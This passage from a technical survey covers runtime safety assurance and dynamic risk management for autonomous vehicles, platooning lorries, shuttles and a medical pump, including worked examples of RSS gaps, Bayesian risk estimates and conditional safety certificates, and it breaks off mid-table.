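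Fraunhofer argues that speed matters because people will not accept slow machines. It cites an IIHS study, which concluded that self-driving cars safer than human drivers would be slower and less comfortable, and pilot studies by German carmakers, in which passengers found automated vehicles slow and hesitant. Waymo's crash record suggests that a robotaxi service can be safer than human drivers and still run commercially, so safety and speed may conflict less than Fraunhofer implies, at least at city speeds.

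Driving too cautiously can also be unsafe. Naumann (2020), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*, warns that other drivers may misunderstand an over-cautious car or take risks to overtake it. A long gap also makes it easier for others to cut in. If a car moves into the middle of the 108 m gap between the lorries, the rear lorry has to drop back about 57 m to restore its distance. Even at 5 m/s slower than the traffic, that takes 11 seconds, during which vehicles behind may run into it. Under RSS, those vehicles would be to blame for a collision, but people would still be hurt. A vehicle that stops at any uncertainty creates the same danger behind it and may block an ambulance.

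Shorter gaps would not prevent all cutting in. Althoff and Lösch found that many drivers merged into gaps that were already too short, so an autonomous vehicle has to cope with cut-ins whatever distance it keeps. The amount of harm that excessive caution causes on real roads is uncertain, because these arguments rest on plausible examples, not crash counts. Excessive caution rarely causes harm in a robot cell, because a stopped robot arm seldom endangers anyone.

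It seems sensible for the lorries to use the gain first for a safety margin and then for driving closer together. A 50 m gap is still less than half the fixed distance, and it remains safe if the braking estimate is off by a third. But lorries form convoys to save fuel in each other's slipstream, and Reich and colleagues point out that this requires distances too short for a human driver to keep safely. At 50 m, much of that saving may be lost. An operator who wants 23 m has to show that the load, the brakes and the radio link are almost never worse than the system's data indicate.

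## How the work is divided between engineers and the running system

In the lorry convoy, engineers in advance write and check the rule for calculating the following distance, and the machines supply the current values. Most proposals for runtime assurance divide the work roughly this way, but differ in how much they leave to the machine.

### From just-in-time certification to dynamic risk management

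Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, discussed systems whose final configuration is set only at installation or while they are running. The configuration data for an aircraft's computers could be 50,000 lines long, and the many possible configurations made testing very difficult. He proposed checking the system against its requirements automatically when it loads, because the check then has to cover only the configuration about to be used. Only automated calculations could move to runtime, so human judgements would have to stay at design time. Engineers would also still have to show beforehand that each component's published model of its own behaviour is accurate.

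A year later, Rushby extended the idea under the name "runtime certification" and stressed that it should not replace assurance before deployment. Engineers take the properties to monitor from the safety case. They prove at design time that the safety requirement follows from the assumptions, and monitors check at runtime the assumptions that the system can observe.

Safety standards allowed systems to change little at runtime. Trapp (2015) writes in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* that IEC 61508 prohibits even moving software to other hardware when a part fails. He concluded that each runtime activity needs assurance comparable to the matching design-time step. For example, connecting to another machine corresponds to integrating components, and a change to the system's own structure corresponds to a modification, which normally requires an impact analysis and renewed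 verification.

*Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider, 2018) combines monitoring, runtime safety models and self-adaptation in one framework and applies it to a single car. Schneider and colleagues' 2024 architecture covers cooperating machines from different manufacturers, and assesses the situation (DRA) separately from the machines' capabilities (DCA).

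### Once round the loop

The architecture is a control loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four use models that engineers have prepared, such as a table of the braking a car can guarantee on different road surfaces.

Monitoring supplies DRA with information about the surroundings, such as traffic, road layout and weather, from the machine's sensors or outside services. DCA receives data on component health, on what partners can guarantee and on conditions that affect the machine's abilities. DRA then rates how dangerous the intended behaviour would be in this situation, while DCA determines what the machine can guarantee, such as a minimum braking rate. Dynamic risk control (DRC) uses both results to plan the limits and configuration that let the machine perform as well as it safely can.

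The nominal function runs alongside and keeps planning the route and steering the car. It has its own safety rules, such as RSS. DRC changes the parameters in those rules, which engineers would otherwise have fixed at design time.

Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway when it starts to rain. The illustrative values below assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time.

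| | Dry road | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Braking the car can guarantee (from DCA) | 7 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Range at which it reliably detects an obstacle (from DCA) | 150 m | 80 m |
| Hardest braking to expect from the car in front (from DRA) | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Speed (set by DRC) | 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Following distance at that speed (set by DRC) | 28 m | 29 m |

The monitors register water on the windscreen and slipping wheels. With the new values from DCA and DRA, the RSS formula requires a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s. But the car would need 135 m to stop for a stationary obstacle and can now detect one at only 80 m, so DRC lowers the speed to 22 m/s. The car can then stop within 77 m, and the required gap falls to 29 m. The nominal function receives the new limits and slows the car at a comfortable 1 m/s². This takes eight seconds, during which the car cannot stop within the range of its sensors.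 A warning from a weather service or from cars further ahead would let it slow down before the rain begins.

*CUBICS* (2026) notes that it may be uncertain whether the car is in rain at all. Designers could have the car adopt the wet values at the first sign of rain and return to the dry ones only after several minutes without any. Poor visibility affects both DCA and DRA, and Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers have to divide this overlap carefully. If both add a margin for the same fog, the car is needlessly slow, but if the designers of each leave the fog to the other, the car has no margin for it.

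Some parts of the loop may also fall short of the highest safety integrity. According to Schneider and colleagues, DCA can meet strict requirements when it only evaluates simple conditions, but DRA may use AI-based models, and nobody knows whether equally effective safety measures exist for those. They therefore want a conventionally developed last layer of defence to be responsible for safety. This works only if every part that can loosen that layer's limits is as trustworthy as the layer itself. If the last layer takes its braking values from the loop, a missed rain shower weakens both the nominal function and its safeguard.

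### Three depths of adaptation

In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), Mario Trapp sorts runtime approaches by how early in the safety process they intervene. Those that intervene latest work at the level of the architecture. Engineers analyse the risks and write the safety concept (the plan of protective measures) entirely at design time, but they approve several configurations of the system and state when each may be used.

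In his example, a sensor measures a car's yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. When the car drives into a foggy valley, the temperature drops and the sensor loses its calibration. The system replaces the sensor with an estimator, a program that works out the yaw rate from other data. Because the estimate is less accurate, the components that use it may need different settings or algorithms, and so may the components that depend on them. For each configuration, engineers write a contract stating what a component guarantees and under which assumptions.

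Such chain reactions can create many cases. Five components that can each work at three levels of quality have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Rushby suggested in 2007 that engineers rank the levels and prove, for each component and each level, that if the component's own faults and everything it receives are at that level or better, its output is too. This example would require 15 proofs.

A system can also change its safety requirements. Trapp describes a people mover, a small driverless vehicle that has to get through crowds. Above 5 km/h, it follows safety concept A and stops as soon as a pedestrian comes too close. With concept A alone, it would never start moving again in a crowd, so it switches to concept B when it is at a standstill. It then watches whether people are paying attention, edges into gaps and checks that people move aside.

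The difference comes from speed. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 5.6 m to stop from 15 km/h but only 0.9 m from 5 km/h. Concept B relies on people moving out of the way, so it also needs sensors and evidence that concept A does not. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a project on a similar problem, in which the robotics group at Kaiserslautern is combining its models with those of Fraunhofer IESE and evaluating them in simulation and on an autonomous shuttle bus.

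The motorway example lies between these two levels. Changing the braking value in RSS looks like an adjustment to a component, but it also changes the distance set by the safety requirement. Trapp accepts treating such cases as architecture if engineers prove during development which values are safe in which situations.

At the deepest level, the system would judge for itself whether a risk is acceptable. Trapp knows of no current approach that does this, including those with names like "dynamic risk assessment". A car may determine that it is not in a certain situation and drop the safety goals that apply only there. It may also recalculate a limit on unintended acceleration, such as "no more than x m/s² for more than y seconds". In both cases, it applies rules that engineers have written and judged to be safe enough.

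It is harder to decide whether algorithms should determine integrity levels at runtime, a question Peter Liggesmeyer, Rasmus Adler and Richard Hawkins raised in the DATE conference session *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*. A car cannot raise a program's integrity while driving. It could detect that it is in a car park, where a braking fault rates only QM, and accept a less rigorously developed component there, but it would still be applying a table that people wrote.

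Deeper adaptation lets a system cope with more, but it is harder to get approved. In *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, Trapp and Schneider (2014) worked backwards through the safety process and considered moving certificates, then safety cases, then verification and finally the HARA to runtime. They thought certificates had the best chance of approval, but certificates cover only circumstances that designers anticipated. To handle new hazards, a system would have to extend its own HARA and rework everything that follows from it, which they thought authorities were unlikely to accept. They had no practical experience to base this on, but the reasoning is convincing because a system that invents safety goals would also have to produce the evidence that it meets them.

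### Which tasks move and which are new

The table shows a plausible division for a system that adapts its architecture and requirements but leaves the judgement of acceptable risk to people.

| Safety activity | Stays at design time | Moves to runtime | New design-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the ODD | Setting its limits | Checking whether the machine is within them | Defining limits that sensors can check |
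| HARA | Finding hazards and deciding which risks are acceptable | Establishing which known situations apply and how risky they are | Choosing the features to observe and modelling their effect on risk |
| Safety requirements | Writing and approving all variants | Selecting a variant and calculating its parameters | Proving which values are safe in which situations |
| Architecture | Designing and approving configurations | Selecting a configuration | Writing a contract for each configuration and analysing the switches between them |
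| Integration with partners | Deciding what a partner must guarantee | Comparing this with what the partner offers | Agreeing on common formats and certifying several variants |
| Verification | Testing components | Checking assumptions during operation | Verifying the monitors, models and switching rules |
| Safety case | Making the argument and having people review it | Supplying current evidence for parts of it | Linking assumptions to monitors |
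| Release | Accepting the residual risk | Nothing | Approving the rules for trading one risk against another |

Engineers keep nearly all their old tasks and gain a new one in every row of the table. For a fixed design, they need one braking value and a reason why it is low enough. For the car in the rain, they need a value for each road condition, a way to recognise the condition and evidence that the car switches values in time. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge the extra engineering but consider it fairly light for conditional certificates, because these build on ordinary safety methods. The work in the last column also depends on a link to the results of design-time verification, but according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), runtime approaches generally lack strong integration with those results. Without that link, a monitor may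 check something that the safety argument does not depend on.

### Who decides which risk is acceptable

Trapp wants people to keep deciding how much risk is acceptable. In his words, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". Even when a car calculates the probability of a collision, engineers have decided beforehand that acting on this number makes the car safe enough.

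According to the abstract of the DATE session, however, assessing risk at runtime "implies moral decision making about acceptability of risks". Adler, a session organiser and co-author of the 2024 architecture, develops this idea in SafeTRANS's *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("Artificial morality in dynamic risk management"). With a conventional machine, either engineers explicitly program what counts as safe, or a person is in control and the question doesn't arise. Nobody can settle every situation in advance for an autonomous machine, so Adler regards how it chooses measures, balances risks and weighs them against benefits as part of its artificial morality.

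He distinguishes this from the familiar dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit. In Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe*, he gives a less dramatic, everyday example of a pedestrian who suddenly appears on the vehicle's left while a cyclist is on its right. Moving away from one brings the car closer to the other, though it will most likely hit neither.

Suppose a shuttle with standing passengers approaches a woman at the kerb. Hard braking would protect her if she stepped out, but it could throw a passenger to the floor. Say that hard braking seriously injures a passenger once in 1,000 times and always prevents an injury to the woman. If the shuttle brakes gently and she steps out, she is seriously injured one time in ten. Let p be the probability that she steps out. If both injuries count equally, the shuttle should brake hard when

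p × 0.1 > 0.001

or in other words when p is above 1%. If an injury to the pedestrian counts double, perhaps because she never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the ride, the threshold falls to 0.5%. If an injury to the passenger counts double, it rises to 2%. At p = 0.8%, the shuttle therefore brakes hard only if the pedestrian counts double.

Trapp is right that the shuttle makes no judgment here, since engineers chose the weights and approved the formula. But the weights are a moral choice, as Adler argues, and the shuttle applies them in situations that nobody on the team has examined. Adler's point is a reason for safety engineers not to settle the rule's content alone, and it is compatible with Trapp's account of who is responsible for the rule. *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, raises the question of whether pedestrians and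 cyclists should have special protection, and adds that companies must program the principles in advance. Someone outside the company can examine a weight of two if it is written down. If a learning algorithm derived the weight from recorded driving and nobody reviewed it, the decision would no longer rest with people in the sense that Trapp intends.

The estimate of p can still be wrong after the weights are approved. If the true value is 3% and the shuttle calculates 0.3%, it brakes gently under all three weightings. Adler (2020) wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system always understands its situation well enough to manage all risks.

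Engineers could avoid weights by setting a risk limit for each person. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report a proposal by Koopman and Widen to treat safety as satisfying a set of constraints, some of them legal or ethical, instead of minimising risk. If the shuttle may expose the pedestrian to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury, it has to brake hard once p exceeds 0.1%. At p = 0.2%, hard braking would spare her a 1 in 5,000 risk but expose a passenger to a 1 in 1,000 risk. The same limit for passengers would rule out hard braking altogether, so when p is above 0.1%, neither way of braking would satisfy both limits.

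The engineers would then have to rank the limits or keep the shuttle out of this situation. If the shuttle detects the woman early and slows to 8 km/h, it can stop within 2 m by braking gently, which protects both her and the passengers. Slowing down delays the passengers by a few seconds each time, and someone still has to decide how often the shuttle should do it for people who are only standing at the kerb.

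## Estimating the risk of the current situation

The shuttle's choice between gentle and hard braking depended on p, the probability that the woman at the kerb would step out. Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) has to estimate such probabilities while the machine is moving. According to Schneider and colleagues, every DRA method involves three tasks. First, engineers choose which features of the situation the machine observes, such as distances, speeds or the weather. The machine then projects these features a few seconds ahead, using assumptions about how people and vehicles behave. Finally, it rates the projected outcome, for instance by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity.

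The planner can treat the rating as a limit while it searches for a path, or a separate program can check the finished path before the car follows it. DRC can also use the rating to adjust parameters such as the braking values in RSS, without considering a specific path.

### Measures based on motion

The simplest methods observe only positions and speeds. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed:

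TTC = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, closes the gap at 10 m/s, so its time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. If the lorry were travelling at 25 m/s, the TTC would be 8 seconds. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) describes the same effect when a vehicle cuts in front of a car. TTC is short while the vehicle is much slower than the car behind it, and grows as their speeds converge.

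When two cars travel at the same speed, TTC is infinite even if they are only 5 m apart. The RSS following distance accounts for this danger, but neither measure accounts for a hazard hidden by the car in front, as in Wolf's example of a car that swerves around a broken-down truck.

Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s on a dry road, with the 28 m gap that RSS required in the motorway example. The car in front is 5 m long and swerves when it is 30 m, or one second, from a stationary truck. The follower is then 63 m from the truck. To stop, it needs 15 m to react and 64 m to brake at 7 m/s², so it hits the truck at about 15 m/s (54 km/h). Until the swerve, its TTC to the car in front was infinite and its gap satisfied RSS.

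A gap of about 45 m would have prevented this crash. An attentive driver might have left that gap after seeing several cars further ahead change lanes one after another. Schneider and colleagues consider TTC and RSS insufficient because neither includes knowledge about how road users interact. An earlier DRA method from their institute also left out interactions, along with road layout, lighting, weather and traffic rules, so that the same measure would work in many situations.

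### Predicting what other drivers will do

Most dynamic risk assessment methods predict what a driver will do from how the car has moved so far. *SINADRA: Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposes also using causes that are visible before the movement changes. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) turns the idea into an open-source program with four steps.

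The program first identifies the class of situation, such as following another car on a motorway. It then uses a Bayesian network to estimate what the other driver intends. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each element has a table of probabilities. When the car observes one element, the program recalculates the probabilities of the others.

Here is one such update, with illustrative numbers. The driver in front brakes hard in 1% of comparable moments. A cue, say brake lights two cars ahead, appears in 60% of hard-braking episodes and in 3% of other moments. In 10,000 moments, that gives:

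| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking follows | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No hard braking | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |

Hard braking follows in 60 of the 357 moments when the cue is present, so the probability rises from 1% to about 17%. If the car checks for the cue and does not detect it, the probability falls to 0.4%.

In the third step, the program converts the intentions into a distribution of trajectories, which is a set of possible paths, each with a probability. The paths on which the car in front brakes hard now have a combined probability of about 17%. The last step rates the risk of the automated car's planned action. If 5% of the hard-braking paths lead to a collision at the current gap, and none of the others do, the probability of a collision has risen from 0.05% to 0.84%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the car would have to lengthen the gap until only 0.3%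 of the hard-braking paths end in a collision.

The rating also has to reflect severity, since a head-on crash is worse than a bump from behind. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) found that calculating risk, which includes severity, took at most 8 microseconds longer than calculating collision probability alone. Both calculations are fast enough for a car to use while planning its path.

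Reich and colleagues demonstrated their program in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. This example showed that the four steps can run together, but not that the probabilities are right. Even if the probabilities closely matched how often vehicles brake in CARLA, that would be weak evidence that they are right for real traffic, because simulated drivers brake according to how they are programmed.

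*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) combined SINADRA with a controller that plans several steps ahead and may break a safety constraint only with a chosen small probability. If a constraint is broken, an emergency braking assistant takes over. The combination drove less cautiously and caused no additional safety violations. The chosen probability determines how often the assistant intervenes, and the paper suggests that the manufacturer, or possibly even the customer, could adjust it. But the controller can keep to this probability only if the Bayesian network's predictions are accurate.

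Engineers can set a network's probabilities using expert judgement or data. In *CRRL* (2026), experts drew the arrows for encounters between two vehicles, such as those from speed and steering to collision, and a program estimated the probabilities from driving logs. *LADRI* (2024) replaces the network with a risk indicator learned from data, which saves engineers from writing the model but makes the result harder to review. *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application* (2025) criticises two earlier learned methods for lacking explainability.

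Missing arrows can badly distort the result. Werling and colleagues warn that a simplified network may be inaccurate when several elements depend on the same cause. Suppose the car also detects traffic slowing in the next lane, and this cue is as informative as the brake lights. If the two cues are independent, the probability of hard braking rises from 17% to 80%. But if the same traffic jam always produces both, the second cue adds no information and the probability should stay at 17%.

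### Tracking the state of the safety barriers

The risk also depends on whether the car's own protection is working. In *ReSonAte* (2021), Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University estimate the risk with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in hazard analysis. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, are on the left of the diagram. The top event, the point at which control over the hazard is lost, is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers on the lines between them can stop one event from leading to the next.

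In their main example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The top event is approaching one of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. A neural network that drives using camera images is the barrier before the top event. The barrier after it is an emergency brake that uses radar. For each threat,

rate of collisions = rate of threats × P(the driving network fails) × P(the emergency brake fails)

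and the rates for the different threats add up.

Suppose a car meets two threats an hour, the driving network fails to handle 5% of them, and the emergency brake fails in 10% of those cases. The collision rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01 an hour. Suppose a monitor then reports that the camera is partly covered, and tests have shown that the network fails to handle 40% of threats in this condition. The rate rises to 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08 an hour. If this continued for an hour, the probability of at least one collision would be 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7%.

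The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently in a given state. Rain weakens both the cameras and the radar, but this causes no error if the car measures the rain and adjusts both probabilities. If heavy rain raised the brake's failure probability to 0.3 as well, the rate would be 0.24 an hour. If the model omitted a shared cause of failure, the estimate would be too low.

Hartsell and colleagues obtained the failure probabilities from simulation. For the driving network, they ran 300 scenes in which the only threat was a vehicle ahead, while the weather and the camera faults varied. If the network failed in k of the n runs with a particular fault, they estimated its failure probability as

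(k + 1) / (n + 2)

so nine failures in 98 runs would give 10%. They repeated this for blur and for blockage in each of three cameras, and added a monitor that detects images unlike the training data. To combine the results, they assumed that these conditions occur independently of one another. They also used the same probabilities for pedestrians as for vehicles, because the network handled both about equally well.

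The test of the estimates used 46 new CARLA scenes with different weather, brightness and camera faults. Over 608 runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. Runs with a higher estimated collision rate tended to have more collisions, although the method overestimated the rate once it exceeded about one a minute.

The changing estimate fitted the collisions better than a single rate for all runs, with a log likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. The log likelihood is higher when a model assigned more probability to what happened. This is strong evidence that the changing estimate contains useful information, though it raised the probability assigned to the outcome of a run by only about 5% on average. The comparison favoured the single rate, because the researchers had calculated it from the same collisions.

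The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its data were much slower. On a powerful desktop computer, the driving network took 0.024 seconds per cycle on its own and 0.217 seconds with the monitors. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels almost 6 m in the additional time.

The researchers also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. These results were preliminary because the team had not yet compared the estimates with actual collisions over many runs.

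### How accurate the estimate has to be

A car fit for public roads crashes too rarely to provide much data for calibrating its risk estimates, unlike a car that crashes about 50 times an hour. Estimates are calibrated if events rated at 1% happen about 1% of the time. The 17% estimate for hard braking is easy to test, because 1,000 appearances of the cue should lead to about 170 episodes. But for situations rated at one collision in ten million hours, it would take about 30 million hours without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher.

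Simulation has the same difficulty. If the driving network passes all 300 test runs, the formula gives a failure probability of 1/302, or 0.33%, whether the true value is one in a thousand or one in a million. If the emergency brake has the same estimated failure probability and two threats arise each hour, the estimated rate is one collision in 46,000 hours. The true rate could be thousands of times lower, or it could be higher if the simulator leaves out something that causes failures on real roads. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random scenes seldom contain the rare combinations that cause accidents in a mature system, and they leave a more targeted search to future work.

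Rough estimates may still be enough, because a machine often only has to rank two situations by danger, which requires less accuracy than certifying an accident rate. In the hard-braking example, suppose the true prior is 0.1% instead of 1%. The cue then raises the probability to 2% instead of 17%, but the scene with the cue is still far more dangerous than the scene without it. Werling and colleagues use rough estimates in a similar way at design time, mainly to filter out harmless situations. The overestimates in the CARLA test would also have little effect on a ranking, since runs with higher estimates still tended to have more collisions.

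Inaccurate risk estimates can still rank the options correctly if the errors affect all of them about equally. Suppose a car estimates the risk of a collision at one in a million for overtaking a slow lorry and one in two million for staying behind it. If both figures are ten times too low, staying is still safer. But if the model leaves out impatient drivers behind the car, the true risk of staying might be one in 500,000, which would make overtaking the safer option.

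The reply also fails when the machine has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Schneider and colleagues want a machine to keep operating with a fault if the fault poses little risk in the current situation. A ranking can show that a braking fault is less dangerous in a car park than on a motorway, but not that driving with the fault in the car park is safe enough. Similarly, ranking two pedestrians by how likely they are to step out does not establish whether p is above the shuttle's 1% threshold for either of them.

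Engineers can avoid much of the problem by using the estimate only to tighten limits they have already justified without it. The car behind the hidden truck could lengthen its RSS gap at the first sign of danger, and a false alarm would delay it only slightly. This does not help the lorries in the convoy, because they are meant to follow more closely than the fixed limit allows, so the absolute value of the estimate matters for them.

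### A pump that adjusts its limits to the patient

In hospitals, too much caution can harm the patient. A patient-controlled painkiller pump gives a dose of a drug, usually an opioid, when the patient presses a button. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing, so the pump limits the doses. A limit low enough to be safe for the most sensitive patients may leave others in pain.

*Dynamic Risk Management for Cooperative Autonomous Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leite, Schneider and Adler, 2018) proposes continuously adjusting such a system based on the patient's characteristics, other contextual information and the safety properties of the connected devices. For example, a pump with a reliable oxygen sensor might allow an extra dose while the patient is breathing well, and return to its fixed limit if the sensor slips off.

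The method was tested in a proof-of-concept simulation with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when the inputs change. This can identify the estimates that most need to be accurate, but it cannot confirm that they are accurate for real patients, who may react to the drug differently from those in the simulation.

### Taking the causes from the hazard analysis

Choosing which features to observe is often the least systematic part of DRA. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive these features systematically from the HARA. Their example is a self-parking car that may hit a pedestrian who was hidden from view. They trace the events that lead to this hazard and list the conditions that affect each event. Rain, fog, the angle of the sun and the car's speed affect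 whether the car detects the pedestrian, while a wet or snowy surface affects braking.

The conditions become elements of a Bayesian network. While the car is driving, the network combines the car's measurements of these conditions with the object detector's uncertainty, which has to be measured separately. It outputs a probability of correct behaviour and a variance that indicates how far to trust that probability. This approach links each runtime input to a hazard that people have reviewed, whereas many learned risk indicators lack such a link.

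The same work uses a learning algorithm to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives, but people still have to check these limits because the resulting rules can contradict each other. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light and visibility. Another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions if there is little rain, so a car driving at 60 km/h in these conditions in dry weather is both inside and outside the ODD.

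### Language models as risk assessors

Even a careful hazard analysis covers only causes that somebody thought of. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, might recognise others because its training data covers far more than driving. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) trained such a model to reason from early signs of danger. In one motorway scene, the trained model treated the brake lights ahead as a sign of a possible hidden hazard and recommended slowing down, while the model before this training kept its speed. In a tunnel, the trained model recognised that a vehicle's load was too high for the ceiling.

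Training had mixed results at blind spots near crossings, on slippery roads and in poor visibility. In these situations, the trained model's output contained fewer unsupported claims about risk, but the model was worse at identifying the actual hazard, so a developer who counted only false alarms would have missed the decline.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested foundation models as lookouts on ships, using 40 scenes with four kinds of anomaly. The weakest answers scored 0.16 on average for recognising the hazard, but 0.33 for the action they proposed. General advice to be careful can be right even when the model has not recognised the hazard. Some models mistook a hazard for a harmless buoy, or noticed a flag without inferring that there were divers in the water. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

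General-purpose models also have difficulty locating dangers exactly. *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that without special training, these models did worse than methods built for driving. The researchers improved the results considerably by generating scene descriptions that included positions, movement and depth, then training a small add-on to the model on examples that paired such descriptions with the matching risks.

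Calibration is a problem here too. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) gave several language models identical scenes with people near the car. One model consistently assigned higher risk levels than the others and rated more scenes as high risk, which the study defined as a level above 4. If a manufacturer replaced one model with another and kept this threshold, the car would become more or less cautious in the same conditions.

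How quickly a system can estimate risk depends on its model and hardware. The system in *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), which decides whether to warn a driver, makes one decision a second and takes about 0.18 seconds for each on a high-end desktop graphics card. If a hazard appears just after one update, the system may take about 1.18 seconds to respond, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 35 m. That delay may be acceptable for an early warning, but it is too long for the system to replace an emergency brake. A car's onboard computer may also be slower than the desktop card.

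An average time also does not guarantee how long any one assessment will take. *LSRE* (2025) points out that even smaller versions of these models lack strict runtime guarantees, and that they often judge single images, which makes it hard to keep their assessments consistent over time. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) treats timing as a safety variable in its own right. None of the evaluation methods it reviewed covered the whole process by which a machine decides whether an action is safe to carry out.

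One way to limit these problems is to have small, fast programs detect hazards and to call on a language model only afterwards. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system, in which the language model explains a hazard after it has been detected. This avoids the delay but gives up the main reason for using a language model, that it might detect a hazard the other programs miss.

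*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) recommends using these models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". A model would describe the scene in a fixed format, including anything it cannot determine, and other components would check the description and reason from it. This seems the most promising role for foundation models in dynamic risk assessment. For example, the model could report whether there are brake lights two cars ahead, and a Bayesian network could convert the report into a probability. Engineers can measure how often such a report is right, which is much harder to do for a general risk score.

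They would also have to specify what happens when the model's output arrives too late. In the hard-braking example, the car should then use the prior of 1%, because the lower figure of 0.4% applies only if the car has checked for the cue and not detected it.

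## Checking what the system and its partners can currently guarantee

Dynamic risk assessment estimates how likely the lorry in front is to brake hard. Whether the lorry behind can then stop in time depends on its own brakes, the radio link and the accuracy of the leader's reported speed. Dynamic capability assessment (DCA) determines what the machines can currently guarantee about these factors.

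This is hardest when the machines come from different manufacturers. Suppose one manufacturer certifies that its lorry reports its speed to within 4 km/h, which is good enough for a driver's display. Another certifies a following lorry assuming that it receives the leader's speed to within 2 km/h. Both certificates are correct, but if the leader drives at 90 km/h and reports 94, the follower's computer overestimates the leader's braking distance by 3.5 m. The follower's safety margin covers only about half of that error, so it drives almost 2 m too close.

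Schneider and colleagues (2024) point out that safe systems do not automatically form a safe whole, because safety depends on the complete system and what it is doing. They propose that one machine direct each cooperation and take responsibility for its safety throughout. That machine's engineers work out in advance what it needs from its partners and what happens if a partner offers less. A car could take part in several cooperations at once, such as a platoon (a convoy of closely spaced vehicles) and an overtaking manoeuvre.

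### What a conditional certificate contains

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, expresses these dependencies in a form that a machine can evaluate. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) builds a ConSert from guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. A guarantee is a safety property that the machine provides, such as "the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high", together with an integrity level. A demand is a guarantee that the machine needs from a partner. Runtime evidence is any other true-or-false condition that the machine can check while running, such as a radio delay below 300 ms.

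A Boolean rule, which combines true and false values, links each guarantee to its conditions:

guarantee = demand 1 AND demand 2 AND … AND evidence 1 AND evidence 2 AND …

Engineers can also use OR where either of two conditions is enough. A ConSert is a set of such rules, one for each level of guarantee, ranked from best to worst. The machine offers the best guarantee whose rule is satisfied. The lowest level usually has no conditions, so it is always available.

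As with an ordinary certificate, safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority check the argument by hand before issuing the certificate. They have to be convinced that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions do. At runtime, the machine only fills in the true and false values.

### One certificate, evaluated twice

The certificate below is for a lorry that follows another. It simplifies one from Reich and colleagues and adds an illustrative delay limit of 100 ms. All conditions in a row must be true.

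| Follower's guarantee | Demand: leader's reported speed | Evidence: radio delay | Evidence: own speed measurement | Gap at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full platooning | At most 2 km/h too high | Below 100 ms | Working | 25 m |
| Reduced platooning | At most 4 km/h too high | Below 300 ms | Working | 33 m |
| No platooning | None | None | None | 108 m |

The first two gaps come from the RSS formula, using dry-road braking values and 0.2 seconds of delay in addition to the radio delay. The last gap is the fixed worst-case distance.

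The leader also has a certificate. It guarantees that the leader's speed value is at most 2 km/h too high if the wheel sensors and a separate estimate from the engine speed both work, and at most 4 km/h too high if only the engine estimate works.

The evaluation starts with the parts that don't depend on other machines and ends with the follower, which is responsible for the platoon. Here the evaluation runs once with a good radio link and once after the link has degraded.

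| Step | Radio delay 60 ms | Radio delay 180 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leader's evidence | Wheel sensors and engine estimate work | The same |
| 2. Leader's guarantee | At most 2 km/h too high | The same |
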